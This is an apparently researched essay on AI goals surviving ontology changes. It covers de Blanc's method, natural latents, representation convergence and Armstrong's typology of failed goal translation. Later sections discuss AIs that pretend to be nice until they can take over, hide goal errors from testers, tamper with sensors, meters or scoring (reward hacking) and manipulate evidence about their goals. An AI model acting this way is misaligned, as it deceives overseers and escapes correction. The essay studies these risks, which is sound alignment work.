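The map φ runs from new states to old ones because U is defined only on old states. φ depends only on how states behave, so if the new model contains a state labelled "atom", the label has no effect on the mapping.

To measure a mismatch, de Blanc uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, written D(P‖Q). It measures how badly Q predicts outcomes that really follow P. It is zero when the two agree, and it grows as Q gives less probability to what actually happens. The total to minimise is:

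Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The first two terms test the old model as a stand-in for the new one, and the last two test the reverse. (The paper's printed formula translates the sensor readings as well, which the sizes of the tables don't allow. Its text describes the version given here.)

### Four cells that turn out to be five

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

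A simple search from random starting points, repeated ten times, produced this φ as its best result:

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column shows how φ translates one new cell. The middle cell is two steps from both ends, unlike any cell in the old corridor, so φ divides it almost equally between old cells 2 and 3.

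Suppose the agent stands in new cell 5 and steps left. Under the new model, it is certain to arrive in new cell 4. The test of the old model starts by using φ to translate new cell 5 into old cell 4. In the old model, a step left from there leads to old cell 3, which φ⁻¹ translates back into new cell 4 with probability 0.715 and into new cell 3 with most of the remaining probability. When one outcome is certain and the approximation gives it probability p, the divergence is log₂(1/p) bits, or about 0.48 bits here. A perfect translation would score 0, and one that gave the right cell a probability of one half would score 1.

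The original goal gives old cell 4 a value of 1 and the other cells 0. To translate it, the agent reads along the bottom row of the table. New cell 5 gets 1 and every other cell gets 0, so the agent's goal is still to stand at the right end.

Suppose the goal had been to stand in the second cell. De Blanc doesn't consider this case, but his φ assigns a value of 1 to new cell 2, 0.503 to new cell 3, and 0 to the others.

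Whether that is a good translation depends on why the designers wanted the agent in the second cell. There might have been a charging socket one step from the left end, or a door two steps from the right end. These are the same place in a four-cell corridor, but in a five-cell corridor the socket is at cell 2 and the door is at cell 3. If the designers meant the door, the agent goes to the wrong cell. If they meant the socket, it goes to the right cell but still assigns value to cell 3, which has none. An agent that added up its utility over time would slightly prefer two minutes in cell 3, for a total utility of 1.006, to one minute in cell 2, for a utility of 1. A better search would not fix this, because neither model records why the designers chose the second cell.

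De Blanc says that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This holds at the ends of the corridor, and old cells 2 and 3 return as themselves about 85% of the time. But new cell 3 returns as itself only 28% of the time, and is more likely to return as either of its neighbours.

### How far the method reaches

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, says he has defined it only for one class of models, and admits that it takes too much computing to use on large models. He doesn't settle how to handle continuous quantities, new sensors or time steps of a different length, so the method doesn't yet cover his own temperature agent, whose atoms have continuous positions and speeds. The search also got stuck at several different solutions, which matters more here than in most computing problems because two solutions can amount to two different goals.

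In practice, he expects programmers to write the goal for one ontology and have it translated to all the others before they switch the agent on. They would have to foresee the whole family of ontologies the agent might adopt. This would work for corridors of unknown length, but not for a discovery nobody had imagined.

In the LessWrong thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader agreed that the problem was important but called the search for specific algorithms "highly premature", since choosing and upgrading an ontology raises so many hard philosophical questions. Another asked why the paper used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which changes if you swap the two distributions.

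The corridor example partly answers the second reader. In the step from new cell 5 to new cell 4, de Blanc treats the new model's prediction as the truth and the translated prediction as the approximation. If he swapped them, the divergence would be infinite, because the translated prediction gives some probability to landing in new cell 3 and the new model gives it none. No pair of maps between these two corridors would then have a finite total. His direction therefore works here and the opposite one doesn't, but a symmetric measure might also have worked, and it might have produced a different φ.

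A coarse φ can also make a goal less precise. Suppose an agent wants to be as far right as possible in a corridor of five cells, and the corridor turns out to have fifty. If φ translates each block of ten new cells into one old cell, the agent values cells 41 and 50 equally. A φ that mixed neighbouring old cells would smooth out the jumps in value between blocks, but the old goal still wouldn't determine how much each new cell should be worth.

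### One heir, several or none

Physicists have kept the concept of temperature through the change that causes problems for de Blanc's agent. In episode 18 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2022), the researcher Stuart Armstrong describes the modern concept of temperature as the derivative of energy with respect to entropy. This definition doesn't require atoms to be basic, so it carries over to quantum physics, and an agent that knew this definition could keep doing its job.

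Armstrong adds that the old concept has a second successor, how hot or cold something feels. Two rooms at the same physical temperature can feel quite different if one is damp and draughty. An agent that heats a laboratory sample needs to track physical temperature, while one that keeps an office comfortable needs to track how warm it feels. Other concepts, such as inertial mass, seem to him to have only one real successor. He suspects that physics makes the problem look easier than it is, because its concepts tend to carry over cleanly to a new ontology and human values may not. Natural latents, a proposed mathematical test for concepts that translate between ontologies, are an attempt to identify in general which concepts carry over.

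*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) argues that "ontological crisis" is an umbrella term for several problems that vary widely in difficulty. The easiest are those with a bridge law, a statement that connects a concept in one theory to a concept in another, as the molecular theory connects heat to the motion of molecules. Problems where one concept matches many things in the new ontology are harder. Pain, for instance, may correspond to one physical state in a human and another in a chimpanzee. The hardest problems involve goals that refer to nothing, such as an instruction to find someone's sister when that person has no sister.

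Tegmark's AI, which works to get souls into heaven, has a goal of this last kind. De Blanc's procedure could still return a map for it, since it looks for the best match available, however poor. Designers would need to check how large the remaining mismatch was and decide when a map was too poor to use.

### Goals about sensor readings

A goal about sensor readings never needs translating, because an agent can change its whole picture of the world and still have the same sensors. For example, AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, tries to maximise the numbers arriving on its reward channel, whatever it believes about where they come from.

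De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory. People build an agent because they want it to change something in the world, and a reward signal only stands in for that change. The agent may find it easier to manipulate the system that produces the signal than to make the change. According to *ontology identification*, if you rewarded AIXI for seeing pictures of diamonds, it would build something to seize control of its webcam and show it pictures of diamonds. A grid AI whose goal is low readings on its waste meters could likewise tamper with the meters while the power plants burned as much fuel as before.

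It is hard to give AIXI a goal about the diamonds themselves. AIXI considers every computer program that might be generating its sensor data. The best of these programs presumably represents the world somehow, but nobody has a general rule for finding the diamonds in that representation. The page suggests restricting the agent to causal models, in which its designers could define diamonds as whatever causes pictures of diamonds. The goal would then be about the world rather than the sensor data. But a photograph of a diamond also causes pictures of diamonds, so someone would still have to specify which cause counts.

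### Goals tied to the first ontology

Designers could instead tie the goal permanently to the ontology in which they wrote it. *Ontology identification* describes an extreme version, AIXI-atomic, which can only model the universe as made of classical atoms. Its goal is to have diamonds made of those atoms.

AIXI-atomic then sees the results of quantum experiments. It can't conclude that atoms have parts, because none of its hypotheses allow for that. The simplest explanation left is that an enormous computer, itself built from classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling what the webcam shows. AIXI-atomic therefore tries to make diamonds in the universe where it thinks this computer is. Nobody can easily say what it would do in our universe, where it no longer believes there is anything worth having. It would behave exactly like an agent that understood quantum physics but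 gave every quantum universe the same value.

The same stubbornness would lead the grid AI in its simulation to the truth. If it could only believe in worlds where energy is conserved and it saw machines run without fuel, it would conclude that a computer in one of those worlds was faking the evidence. It would be right, and it would keep its goal. But the designers can't rely on this, because if they are wrong about the real world, the same rule would stop the AI from finding out.

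A milder version lets the AI believe whatever the evidence supports and makes it use the old concepts only to judge outcomes. It might predict the weather with quantum fields, then convert the forecast into degrees before evaluating it. This avoids the imaginary computer but still requires the conversion that φ was meant to provide, so the AI would still need to know which old cell the middle of the corridor belonged to.

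### Rescuing the utility function

People also adopt new ontologies, and they rarely lose all their values when they do. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, proposes that, by default, if something you value turns out to consist of smaller parts, you should value those parts, arranged in that way, as you valued the original.

Yudkowsky gives the example of a species that values warmth for its own sake. Its scientists discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Some members despair because they conclude that the universe contains no real heat. Others reply that warm water has as much heat as it ever did, and that they now know what heat consists of. According to Yudkowsky, "there is really no such thing as heat" expresses the value judgment that only a basic, indivisible heat would be worth having, though it sounds like a statement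 about physics. The scientists' discovery doesn't support that judgment.

Some rescues are more complicated. If the species had valued both the heat of a fireplace and the "heat" of chilli peppers, it would have to decide whether to keep valuing both.

A false theory may also have shaped the goal. Suppose the species had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and had concluded that caloric was what mattered. After discovering that heat is the motion of particles, it could look for whatever most resembles caloric, perhaps electricity, and start to value that. Yudkowsky thinks it would be more sensible to "rewind" by going back to the feeling of warmth that came before the theory and attaching that feeling to moving particles.

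Rewinding could have helped the agent in the corridor. If the agent had known that its designers sent it to the second cell to charge its battery, it could have gone back to that purpose and looked for the socket. Rewinding could also help the AI that believed in souls, if that AI knew that its programmers had cared about people's welfare before they had a theory of heaven.

The proposal is also hardest to apply to machines here. A person who stops believing in caloric still feels warm by the fire, but an AI whose whole goal is a formula about caloric has nothing earlier than the formula to go back to. An AI that learned its goals from human writing and feedback might have more to draw on, but its designers would have to check that it used this material when its concepts changed.

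Logic doesn't force an agent to carry out the rescue either. Arbital compares an agent that has erased all its feelings about warmth with one that values the motion of particles. Both are consistent and neither wants to become the other, so a confused agent that only wants to be consistent could turn into either. Yudkowsky's argument for the rescue appeals to the intuitions of people who haven't yet made up their minds. He thinks it lucky that humans can't rewrite their own code, since someone who decides they shouldn't care about warmth still has the old feelings and may change their mind. An AI that edited itself might not have the chance to reconsider.

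### Stored examples

Instead of defining a diamond, designers could also have the AI store labeled pictures of real diamonds and of glass. Whenever its ontology changed, it would look for the category in the new ontology that fit the labels. After learning nuclear physics, it could redescribe all its diamonds in the new terms.

Examples often fit several categories, however. In AXRP, Armstrong describes a toy problem in which every picture of a smiling person has the word "happy" written on it and every picture of an unsmiling person has the word "sad". An AI rewarded for "happy" pictures may have learned to look for smiles or for the word. The two always go together until the AI can change the writing, and then it can put "happy" on a picture of someone miserable. Armstrong's company has published a benchmark in which the AI has to notice that such features no longer match and propose several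 possibilities for what the reward was for.

There are usually far more candidates than people notice. In another of his examples, each picture shows one handwritten digit above another, and during training the two digits are always the same. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of each digit would also be enough to sort the pictures. The AI can learn which differences matter only from new pictures, even if they have no labels. If many of them have a zero above a one, the choice is between top and bottom. If the left halves of the digits match one number and the right halves match another, the choice is between left and right.

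The candidate goal that best fits the training data may also be the worst one. If the AI learns from videos of happy people, the goal "make videos of happy people" fits perfectly. Armstrong strongly believes, though he says he has not proved it, that real human happiness would fit almost as well, since an AI with a good world model would easily find it. Designers could then rule out the first goal and be left with something close to what they wanted. If he is wrong, they would need many more examples or a much more careful definition.

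In a short LessWrong note in January 2016, Armstrong suggested that an ontological crisis and an AI's failure outside its training environment might be the same problem. In both, the AI has learned to rely on regularities that no longer hold. In 2022, he described a continuum on the AXRP podcast, from a car in a new colour to a change of ontology.

The reply is that an ontological crisis and a failure outside the training environment need different fixes. In an ontological crisis, the regularities are still there and the AI only computes them differently, so stored examples are enough to find them again. Outside the training environment, the examples may not cover the new situation, and even a smarter agent would then need more data.

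The reply works for diamonds, because every diamond in the AI's collection still has four neighbours for each carbon atom, whatever carbon consists of. It doesn't work for the second cell of the corridor. Every example from the four-cell corridor fits both "one step from the left" and "two steps from the right", so the change of ontology creates an ambiguity that more of those examples wouldn't resolve. Armstrong seems right about such cases. The grid AI's record frost is still a different case, because the engineers know what they want and the AI lacks practice in providing it.

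When the examples run out, the AI could ask its programmers. *Ontology identification* describes this as an obvious idea that would often be needed. For example, once the diamond maker learns about neutrons, it must decide whether carbon-14, a heavier form of carbon with the same chemistry, counts as carbon. The answer depends on what its programmers want, so learning more physics won't settle it. But to ask them, the AI has to recognise them. If its goal system describes them as things made of basic carbon atoms, the discovery that removes diamonds from its ontology also removes its programmers. An AI would do better to ask before it gives up the old ontology, while it can still recognise them.

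## Which concepts carry over to a new ontology

A goal survives a change of ontology if the agent can still find, in its new model of the world, the things the goal is about. De Blanc's method searches for the best match after the change, but a faithful match may not exist. Good predictions don't guarantee one, because two models can make exactly the same predictions with completely different internal concepts, a problem Quine made famous.

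Two AIs might forecast a city's electricity demand equally well, minute by minute, even though one tracks households, factories and the weather while the other tracks thousands of recurring patterns in the current, none of which corresponds to a household. Engineers who wanted the second AI to keep every household supplied would have to find households somewhere in those patterns, and they couldn't tell from the accuracy of its forecasts whether this was possible.

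### Two agents and a coin

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) work out when such a translation must exist in *Natural Latents*. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who reason by the rules of probability and have each modeled the same environment. Their models make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each model explains these observations with a latent variable, a quantity the agent never observes directly. Alice's latent, Λᴬ, may be nothing like Bob's, Λᴮ. She wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of his, whatever latent he uses. For an agent that changes its ontology, Alice's model is the old one and Bob's is the new one.

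Alice gets her guarantee exactly when her latent meets two conditions, which make it a natural latent:

- **Mediation:** once you know Λ, learning X₁ doesn't change what you expect from X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** you can work out Λ from either observation alone. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Bob's latent only has to meet the first condition.

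For example, a mint might make equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 60% of the time and one that lands heads 40% of the time. Alice takes one coin and tosses it in two batches of 100, X₁ and X₂. Her latent is the kind of coin. Mediation holds exactly, because once you know the kind, the first batch doesn't help you predict the second. Redundancy nearly holds, because you can usually tell the kind from either batch. A 60% coin lands heads fewer than 50 times in only about one batch in 60.

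Bob has never thought of coins as coming in kinds. His latent is the distance, in micrometres, between the coin's centre of mass and its middle. If that distance fully explains why the two batches resemble each other, anything the batches have in common must depend on it. Both batches reveal the kind of coin, so Bob's distance must reveal it too, and Alice can translate his distance into a kind.

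The proof that Alice needs redundancy uses a stranger choice of latent for Bob. He could use the first batch itself, X₁, because once he knows X₁, learning it again tells him nothing more about the second batch. He could also use the second batch, for the same reason. To guarantee that Bob can derive Alice's latent from his own in both cases, her latent must be computable from either batch. If her latent were the kind of coin plus the initials of the worker who made it, mediation would still hold, but no number of tosses would reveal the initials, and Bob might have no concept of them.

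### Concepts that almost qualify

Few interesting concepts meet both conditions exactly. Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall in redundancy with the conditional entropy H(Λ | X₁), the average number of bits of information about Λ that you still lack after seeing X₁. It is 0 if you are certain and 1 if you are as unsure as you would be about a fair coin toss. If ε_red is the error in redundancy and ε_med is the error in mediation, their theorem gives

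H(Λᴬ | Λᴮ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

For the mint's coins, one batch leaves about 0.083 bits of uncertainty about the kind of coin, and the error in mediation is 0. Bob's latent therefore leaves at most 0.17 bits of uncertainty about the kind of coin, roughly the same as being 97.5% sure. With batches of 1,000 tosses, the uncertainty practically disappears.

In the paper's example, a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone tosses the coin in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. Knowing one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's majority side, so by the theorem, knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits. Most of that uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. The majority side isn't a natural latent, though, because it fails mediation. Coins that land heads 55% and 95% of the time have the same majority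 side, so even if you know that side, the first batch still helps you predict the second.

Temperature carries over much better. In a gas that has settled in a closed container, any small region gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature. Once you know the temperature, the exact motion of the molecules in one region gives almost no further information about a distant region. Wentworth and Lorell therefore expect temperature to be approximately natural, which should help de Blanc's agent, whose goal is like a thermostat's. A quantum model that explains how the regions are related should contain enough information to recover the temperature.

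### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two chosen observations, but they can disagree about everything else. It can therefore still apply when an agent changes its ontology because some of its old predictions failed, as often happens. For example, classical physics is wrong about electrons but makes the same predictions as quantum physics about the steam in a boiler, so a concept that meets the conditions for the steam can carry over from one theory to the other.

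A world with different laws is a harder case. In one of the paper's examples, a process preserves some quantity while scrambling everything else. The preserved quantity is approximately a natural latent between the start and the end, because you can read it off at either time. In our world, the total energy in a sealed, insulated box can play this role. In the grid AI's simulation, where machines create energy, the total at noon no longer determines the total at one o'clock, so redundancy fails. The AI's goal depends on this concept. Other concepts might carry over. A simulated turbine still occupies one place and mainly affects what is near it, so the AI would probably still have a use for "turbine".

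Welfare may meet neither condition, even in our world. A person's medical record and bank statement each contain some information about how well their life is going, but neither is enough to determine it. Knowing the person's welfare doesn't make the two records independent either, since an illness can appear in the medical record and also lower the income shown on the bank statement. Wentworth and Lorell say that natural latents don't always exist.

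A concept that fails the conditions may still translate into a particular new ontology, but Alice can't be sure of it in advance. Where she does have the guarantee, it is only that some function from Bob's latent to hers exists. Somebody still has to find that function, and it may be very long.

### How alike trained networks are

The mathematics doesn't establish how often real minds end up with the same concepts, but Wentworth and Lorell think they usually do. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before hearing it. Engineers can also merge parts of different neural networks and get a working system.

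In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks grow more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, even when they learn from different kinds of data. A representation is the list of numbers that a network computes for an input. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes images, text and brain activity as projections of one underlying reality.

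To test the hypothesis, researchers give photographs to a vision model and their captions to a language model. For each photograph, they find the ten others that the vision model represents most similarly. They do the same for its caption in the language model, then count how many of the ten captions belong to the ten photographs. With 1,000 photographs, about 1% would match by chance if the models were unrelated. Huh and colleagues found that the overlap grew as models became more capable. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but adds that nobody agrees on what the networks are converging to.

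Measures that compare the whole arrangement of the data at once turned out to be less reliable. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that these scores can rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. Networks that compute more numbers for each input look more alike by chance. Deeper networks also tend to score higher because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 40 layers each have 1,600 pairs of layers to compare, so the best score will be high partly by chance.

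To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that captions no longer matched their photographs, and repeated the whole calculation many times, including the search for the best layers. They then counted only the similarity above what the shuffled data typically produced. The convergence in the global measures largely disappeared but the overlap in neighbours remained, which means the networks were similar in which things they placed close together, but not in how close they placed them.

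That result is now in dispute. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that correcting a maximum over layers can itself remove a trend. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction turned a positive trend with model size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). When they instead compared fixed layers in the middle or at the end of the networks, the trend kept its sign. They consider global convergence an open question.

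*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) offers some evidence for a shared global structure. It compares the trees of short links that connect all the items in a dataset and finds that these trees also become more alike. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links two models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree comparison mostly repeats the local result.

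The measured overlap also depends on the number of photographs. Koepke and colleagues found in 2026 that neighbour overlap drops sharply on larger test sets, and concluded that models share only a coarse structure. Shi and colleagues reply that larger sets make the test stricter. A golden retriever's ten nearest neighbours may be other dogs in a set of 1,000 photographs, but in a set of a million they may all be golden retrievers in the same pose, and two models can easily disagree about which of those are closest. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the set, the overlap stayed nearly stable in several of their comparisons.

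The safest conclusion is that different networks group things in similar ways. This should help an AI whose goal only requires it to tell diamonds from glass. It helps less if the goal requires exact comparisons, such as how much wasted gas would be as bad as an hour without power.

### The case against universal concepts

All these networks learned from photographs that people took and text that people wrote. People photograph dogs and write about dogs, so a vision model and a language model would both end up with a concept of dogs even if dogs weren't a distinct category in physics. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) studies convergence using invented languages that share their upper grammar rules but differ in the lower ones. The researchers built in the shared structure that the networks could discover. Human culture may give ordinary training data a shared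 structure in the same way.

Adding more data wouldn't fully answer this objection. Satellite images and medical scans also come from instruments people designed, at scales people chose. A network that learned only from simulations of particles might group things in ways that have no counterpart in our photographs. The grid AI in its simulation is in a similar position, since it spends a long time learning from a world no human has described.

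Even in simple cases from the history of physics, older theories don't reduce neatly to more basic ones. This is a deeper objection to universal concepts, because hopes for them often rest on old concepts reappearing inside the new theory through such reductions. Galileo held that objects falling near the ground accelerate at a constant rate. In Newton's theory, gravity gets slightly stronger as an object falls, so Galileo's law is only an approximation. Newton's "mass" and Einstein's agree in everyday conditions but play different parts in the two theories.

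Explaining what happens at the border between two theories sometimes requires separate concepts. The bright curved lines at the bottom of a swimming pool, for example, are places where many light rays come together. Ray theory wrongly predicts infinite brightness there. Wave theory predicts the right brightness, but physicists still use rays to explain where the lines fall. The philosopher Robert Batterman argues from such cases that neither theory alone fully explains them. If he is right, an AI that moved to a better theory might find that an old concept carried over in some conditions but not in others.

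A concept can be a natural latent without having the same microscopic basis everywhere. A gas of molecules and a gas of light particles can both have a temperature, although their parts are completely different. Temperature qualifies in each gas if it can be estimated from any region and explains what distant regions have in common. Critics also point out that temperature has no single microscopic basis, but this is a weak objection to natural latents because they don't require one.

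A better objection is that Wentworth and Lorell assume Alice and Bob already agree on how to divide the world into parts, X₁ and X₂. The choice of division can matter, as it does when a physicist calculates the entropy of a gas and the answer depends on how finely she sorts its possible states. Two agents in our world would probably find some common division, because things mostly affect what is near them and an agent gains little by treating pieces of distant places as one object. An agent with very different senses might still divide things differently.

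These objections give reason to doubt that every possible mind will share our concepts, but much less reason to doubt that an AI trained on human text and working among humans will share many of them.

### Would a strong AI use human concepts?

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is broader than the theorem. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a LessWrong post, breaks it into parts. The first is that a small summary of a physical system usually contains everything about it that matters far away. For example, an engineer across the city needs to know a turbine's output but not the positions of its molecules. The other parts are that these summaries are the concepts people use every day, and that many different kinds of mind will arrive at them.

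Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, suggests that this hypothesis explains most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky about AI risk. On his reading, Yudkowsky expects a strong AI to use concepts fundamentally alien to ours, at least where it matters. If human concepts had no faithful translation in such an AI, Wentworth argues, it couldn't reliably follow instructions, because it couldn't represent what they meant. If it wanted to keep humans around, it would keep whatever fitted its own concept of "human", and might replace us with something that took fewer resources. Wentworth would then consider a 99% chance of doom reasonable. He gives Yudkowsky's view a weight of perhaps 10–20%.

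Yudkowsky answered the next day in a comment that took a more moderate position. He wrote that he wouldn't be surprised to find thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects larger differences in concepts to do with action, and the largest in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. "Easy to understand" is one example, since what is easy depends on who is trying to understand. An AI that feels no effort may have no such concept. Yudkowsky thinks that human values are heavily reflective, and that corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, is too.

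A year and a half later, Wentworth agreed that an AI wouldn't use reflective concepts internally as people do. He thought it might still need them to predict people, and that engineers might be able to use them there. He had also come to suspect that corrigibility isn't a reflective concept. And he mainly wants early AIs for science and engineering, where reflective concepts matter less.

By this point neither was defending the idea of a wholly alien mind, which Davidson's argument about translation implies would be hard even to recognise. They still disagreed about whether the concepts that matter most for a goal would carry over. The theorem partly supports each side. Electrons leave traces everywhere, so different observers can find them from different evidence, but "easy for me to understand" leaves most of its traces in one kind of mind, so other observers have less evidence from which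 to find it.

One commenter on the post argued that an AI with wholly alien concepts would be less dangerous than it sounds. If it couldn't understand what we want, it couldn't understand our physics books either, and would have to rediscover science through slow experiments while people could still unplug it. This is a good reply to the extreme case, but it is weaker if the AI shares our concept of an electron and lacks our concept of welfare.

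### Describing a concept and wanting it

An AI can have a concept in its world model without using it in its goal, so a language model's ability to discuss human values at length doesn't rule out a translation problem. For example, a historian of medicine can explain the theory of the four humours and predict which patients a medieval doctor would bleed, but she wouldn't bleed a patient herself, because to her the theory is only a fact about what medieval doctors believed.

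The returning grid AI could treat "waste" in the same way. If its engineers ask whether burning gas to heat an empty building is wasteful, it can use an accurate model of the engineers to answer, correctly, that they would call it wasteful. But its own goal might refer to some quantity it learned to track in the simulation, where fuel was unnecessary, and the engineers could ask many such questions without discovering this.

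A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* doubts that human concepts allow the best possible predictions. On this view, a very capable AI that wanted better predictions would have to think in other terms, but it could still model our flawed concepts in order to understand us.

Wentworth illustrates this with an AI that models everything directly as quantum fields. It could pass a physics exam by simulating the examiner and choosing whichever marks on the paper led to a high grade, without needing to think about the questions as a person would. He doesn't expect real AIs to work this way, and it would take an impossible amount of computing. But if you told such an AI to improve a company in a way you would accept, it would pursue its own version of "company" and "accept".

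Someone in the same discussion replied that the AI could always check by predicting what a human would answer. That works well while a human is there, but another participant pointed out that a deployed AI will often act where no human is watching or where the situation is too complicated for a human to judge. It then has to rely on whatever it learned to use as a stand-in for human approval, and like the word "happy" on Armstrong's pictures, that may stop matching people's real reactions in new cases.

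If human concepts do exist inside an AI, engineers could try to use them to direct its behaviour. *The Plan* (2025), an outline of Wentworth's research programme, proposes searching an AI's internal concepts for a good target and then redirecting the AI's planning towards it. Engineers would have to find the human concept of waste inside the AI and connect it to the part that chooses actions. They would also have to recheck that connection whenever the AI's ontology changed.

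## From a damaged goal to unpredictable or hostile behaviour

If no faithful translation of a goal exists, or nobody finds it, the AI will act on a damaged goal. Even a small ambiguity can produce very strange behaviour. Stuart Armstrong's 2011 typology covers what happens when methods like de Blanc's fail. Its first example is an agent that believes in Newton's physics and wants to maximise people's pleasure over time. The agent then discovers relativity, in which moving clocks run slow. Someone travelling at about 87% of the speed of light ages half as fast as people on Earth, so 80 years of that person's life take 160 years on Earth.

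Once the agent adopts relativity, "pleasure over time" can mean two things. If the agent measures time by clocks on Earth, a happy traveller stays happy for twice as long, so the agent has a reason to accelerate happy people to nearly the speed of light. If it counts the years that people experience before a fixed date on Earth, travellers experience half as many, so the agent may forbid people from moving. Armstrong lists both behaviours as possible. The two measures always agreed in Newton's physics, so the designers had no reason to choose between them.

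### Armstrong's five outcomes

Armstrong sorts the results of a failed translation by how much of the old goal is left and whether the AI can still act on it.

| Outcome | Likelihood | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| The AI can't comprehend the world | Very unlikely | None |
| Completely scrambled goal, beyond the AI's influence | Uncertain | Low |
| Scrambled goal, open to the AI's influence | More likely than a goal beyond its influence | Very high |
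| Old goal with a lot of noise | No estimate | Maximal |
| Old goal with some noise | No estimate | High |

He thinks an AI is very unlikely to lose its understanding of the world altogether, because its observations and deductions will have led it to the new ontology. His rating of "none" for this case seems too low for an AI that people depend on, since the city could still lose power.

As an example of a goal beyond the AI's influence, suppose the grid AI's new goal gives each exact arrangement of the air molecules above the city its own random score between 0 and 1. Whether the AI starts a power station or leaves it off, it can't control which of the enormous number of possible arrangements the air ends up in, so both actions have an expected score of almost exactly 0.5. Armstrong thinks an AI in this position would most likely become catatonic.

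Armstrong considers it more likely that a scrambled goal would be alien to people but still depend on what the AI does. The grid AI might want as many turbines as possible to spin at a prime number of turns per minute. He expects such an AI to gather power and influence, and to pretend to be nice until it can take over. The only reassurance he offers is that people may notice a goal this bizarre.

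In the last two rows, the new goal resembles the old one with errors mixed in. These are errors only by our standards, so the AI has no reason to report them.

### Why a near miss can be worse than confusion

Armstrong considers a noisy copy of the old goal more dangerous than total confusion because the AI still acts competently and people have trouble seeing that anything is wrong. Suppose engineers test the returning grid AI in 100 randomly chosen situations. If its new goal leads to a different action in half of all situations, they are practically certain to notice. If it does so in one situation in a thousand, they have a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. An AI that makes a thousand decisions a day would take about one wrong action a day after passing this test.

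The errors can also be serious. The grid AI's old goal might have counted heating empty buildings as waste, while its new goal counts heating any building where nobody is moving. The two goals lead to the same behaviour all summer, but on the first freezing night the AI turns off the heating in a nursing home where everyone is asleep. Armstrong's general reason for concern is that human values are complex, so a goal that captures most of them can still leave out something people can't do without.

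He sees a small chance that things turn out less badly if there is only a little noise, because safety precautions inside the goal may partly survive. He mentions value learning, in which the AI treats its goal as something to learn from people, and utility indifference, which aims to give the AI the same expected score whether or not people change its goal. One commenter on the typology doubted that indifference worked even before any damage. An AI whose goal depends on evidence about what the goal should be may be able to influence that evidence, and would then have a motive to do so.

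The same commenter questioned the ranking, arguing that an AI as clever as a person would know that it helps to keep the people watching it happy, so even one with a completely scrambled goal would take care to look normal. This is a good objection because Armstrong expects such an AI to pretend to be nice, so his ranking holds only if the AI is bad at pretending. An AI that wants prime-numbered turbines has to fake its behaviour in nearly every test, and one slip could expose it, while an AI with a near-miss goal can act naturally in almost all of them.

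The commenter was also sceptical of the whole exercise because it assumes that designers write a goal and a set of possible worlds in one ontology, which the commenter thought quite unlikely. In more realistic designs, an AI constantly has to extend its values to new situations. If it did this successfully before an ontological crisis, the commenter thought it overwhelmingly likely to continue to do so.

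### Whether a confused AI would stop acting

Other objections concerned the catatonic AI. One commenter thought Armstrong was imagining it as a bewildered person who spins around and falls over. But a machine's parts may go on working after its overall goal has stopped making sense.

The commenter's example is an AI that has built a subsystem to manage its memory. The subsystem does some planning, but normally it serves the AI's overall goal. If that goal stops favouring any action over another, the memory manager still ranks some actions above others. Another automatic process keeps rewriting the AI's code, now guided only by the memory manager. The AI eventually becomes an agent whose goal is to manage memory. In the grid AI, such a subsystem might keep buying computers and connecting them to the city's supply. The commenter admitted that the details were rough.

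A real program has had a milder fault of this sort. Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built around 1980, invented its own rules of thumb and scored them for usefulness. Turchin and Denkenberger mention in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* that one of these rules tampered with the scoring. They also describe what might happen if an AI running the whole world halted. Power supplies and brain implants that depended on it would stop, while its robots might keep running unsupervised, and military drones among them could start wars.

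Designers who want an AI to shut down quietly if its goal becomes meaningless would have to write that into the goal in advance. Otherwise, the agent would have no preference for being switched off over any other outcome. The request also needs careful wording, because an AI with the goal of making the world as quiet and harmless as possible would have reason to intervene in it extensively.

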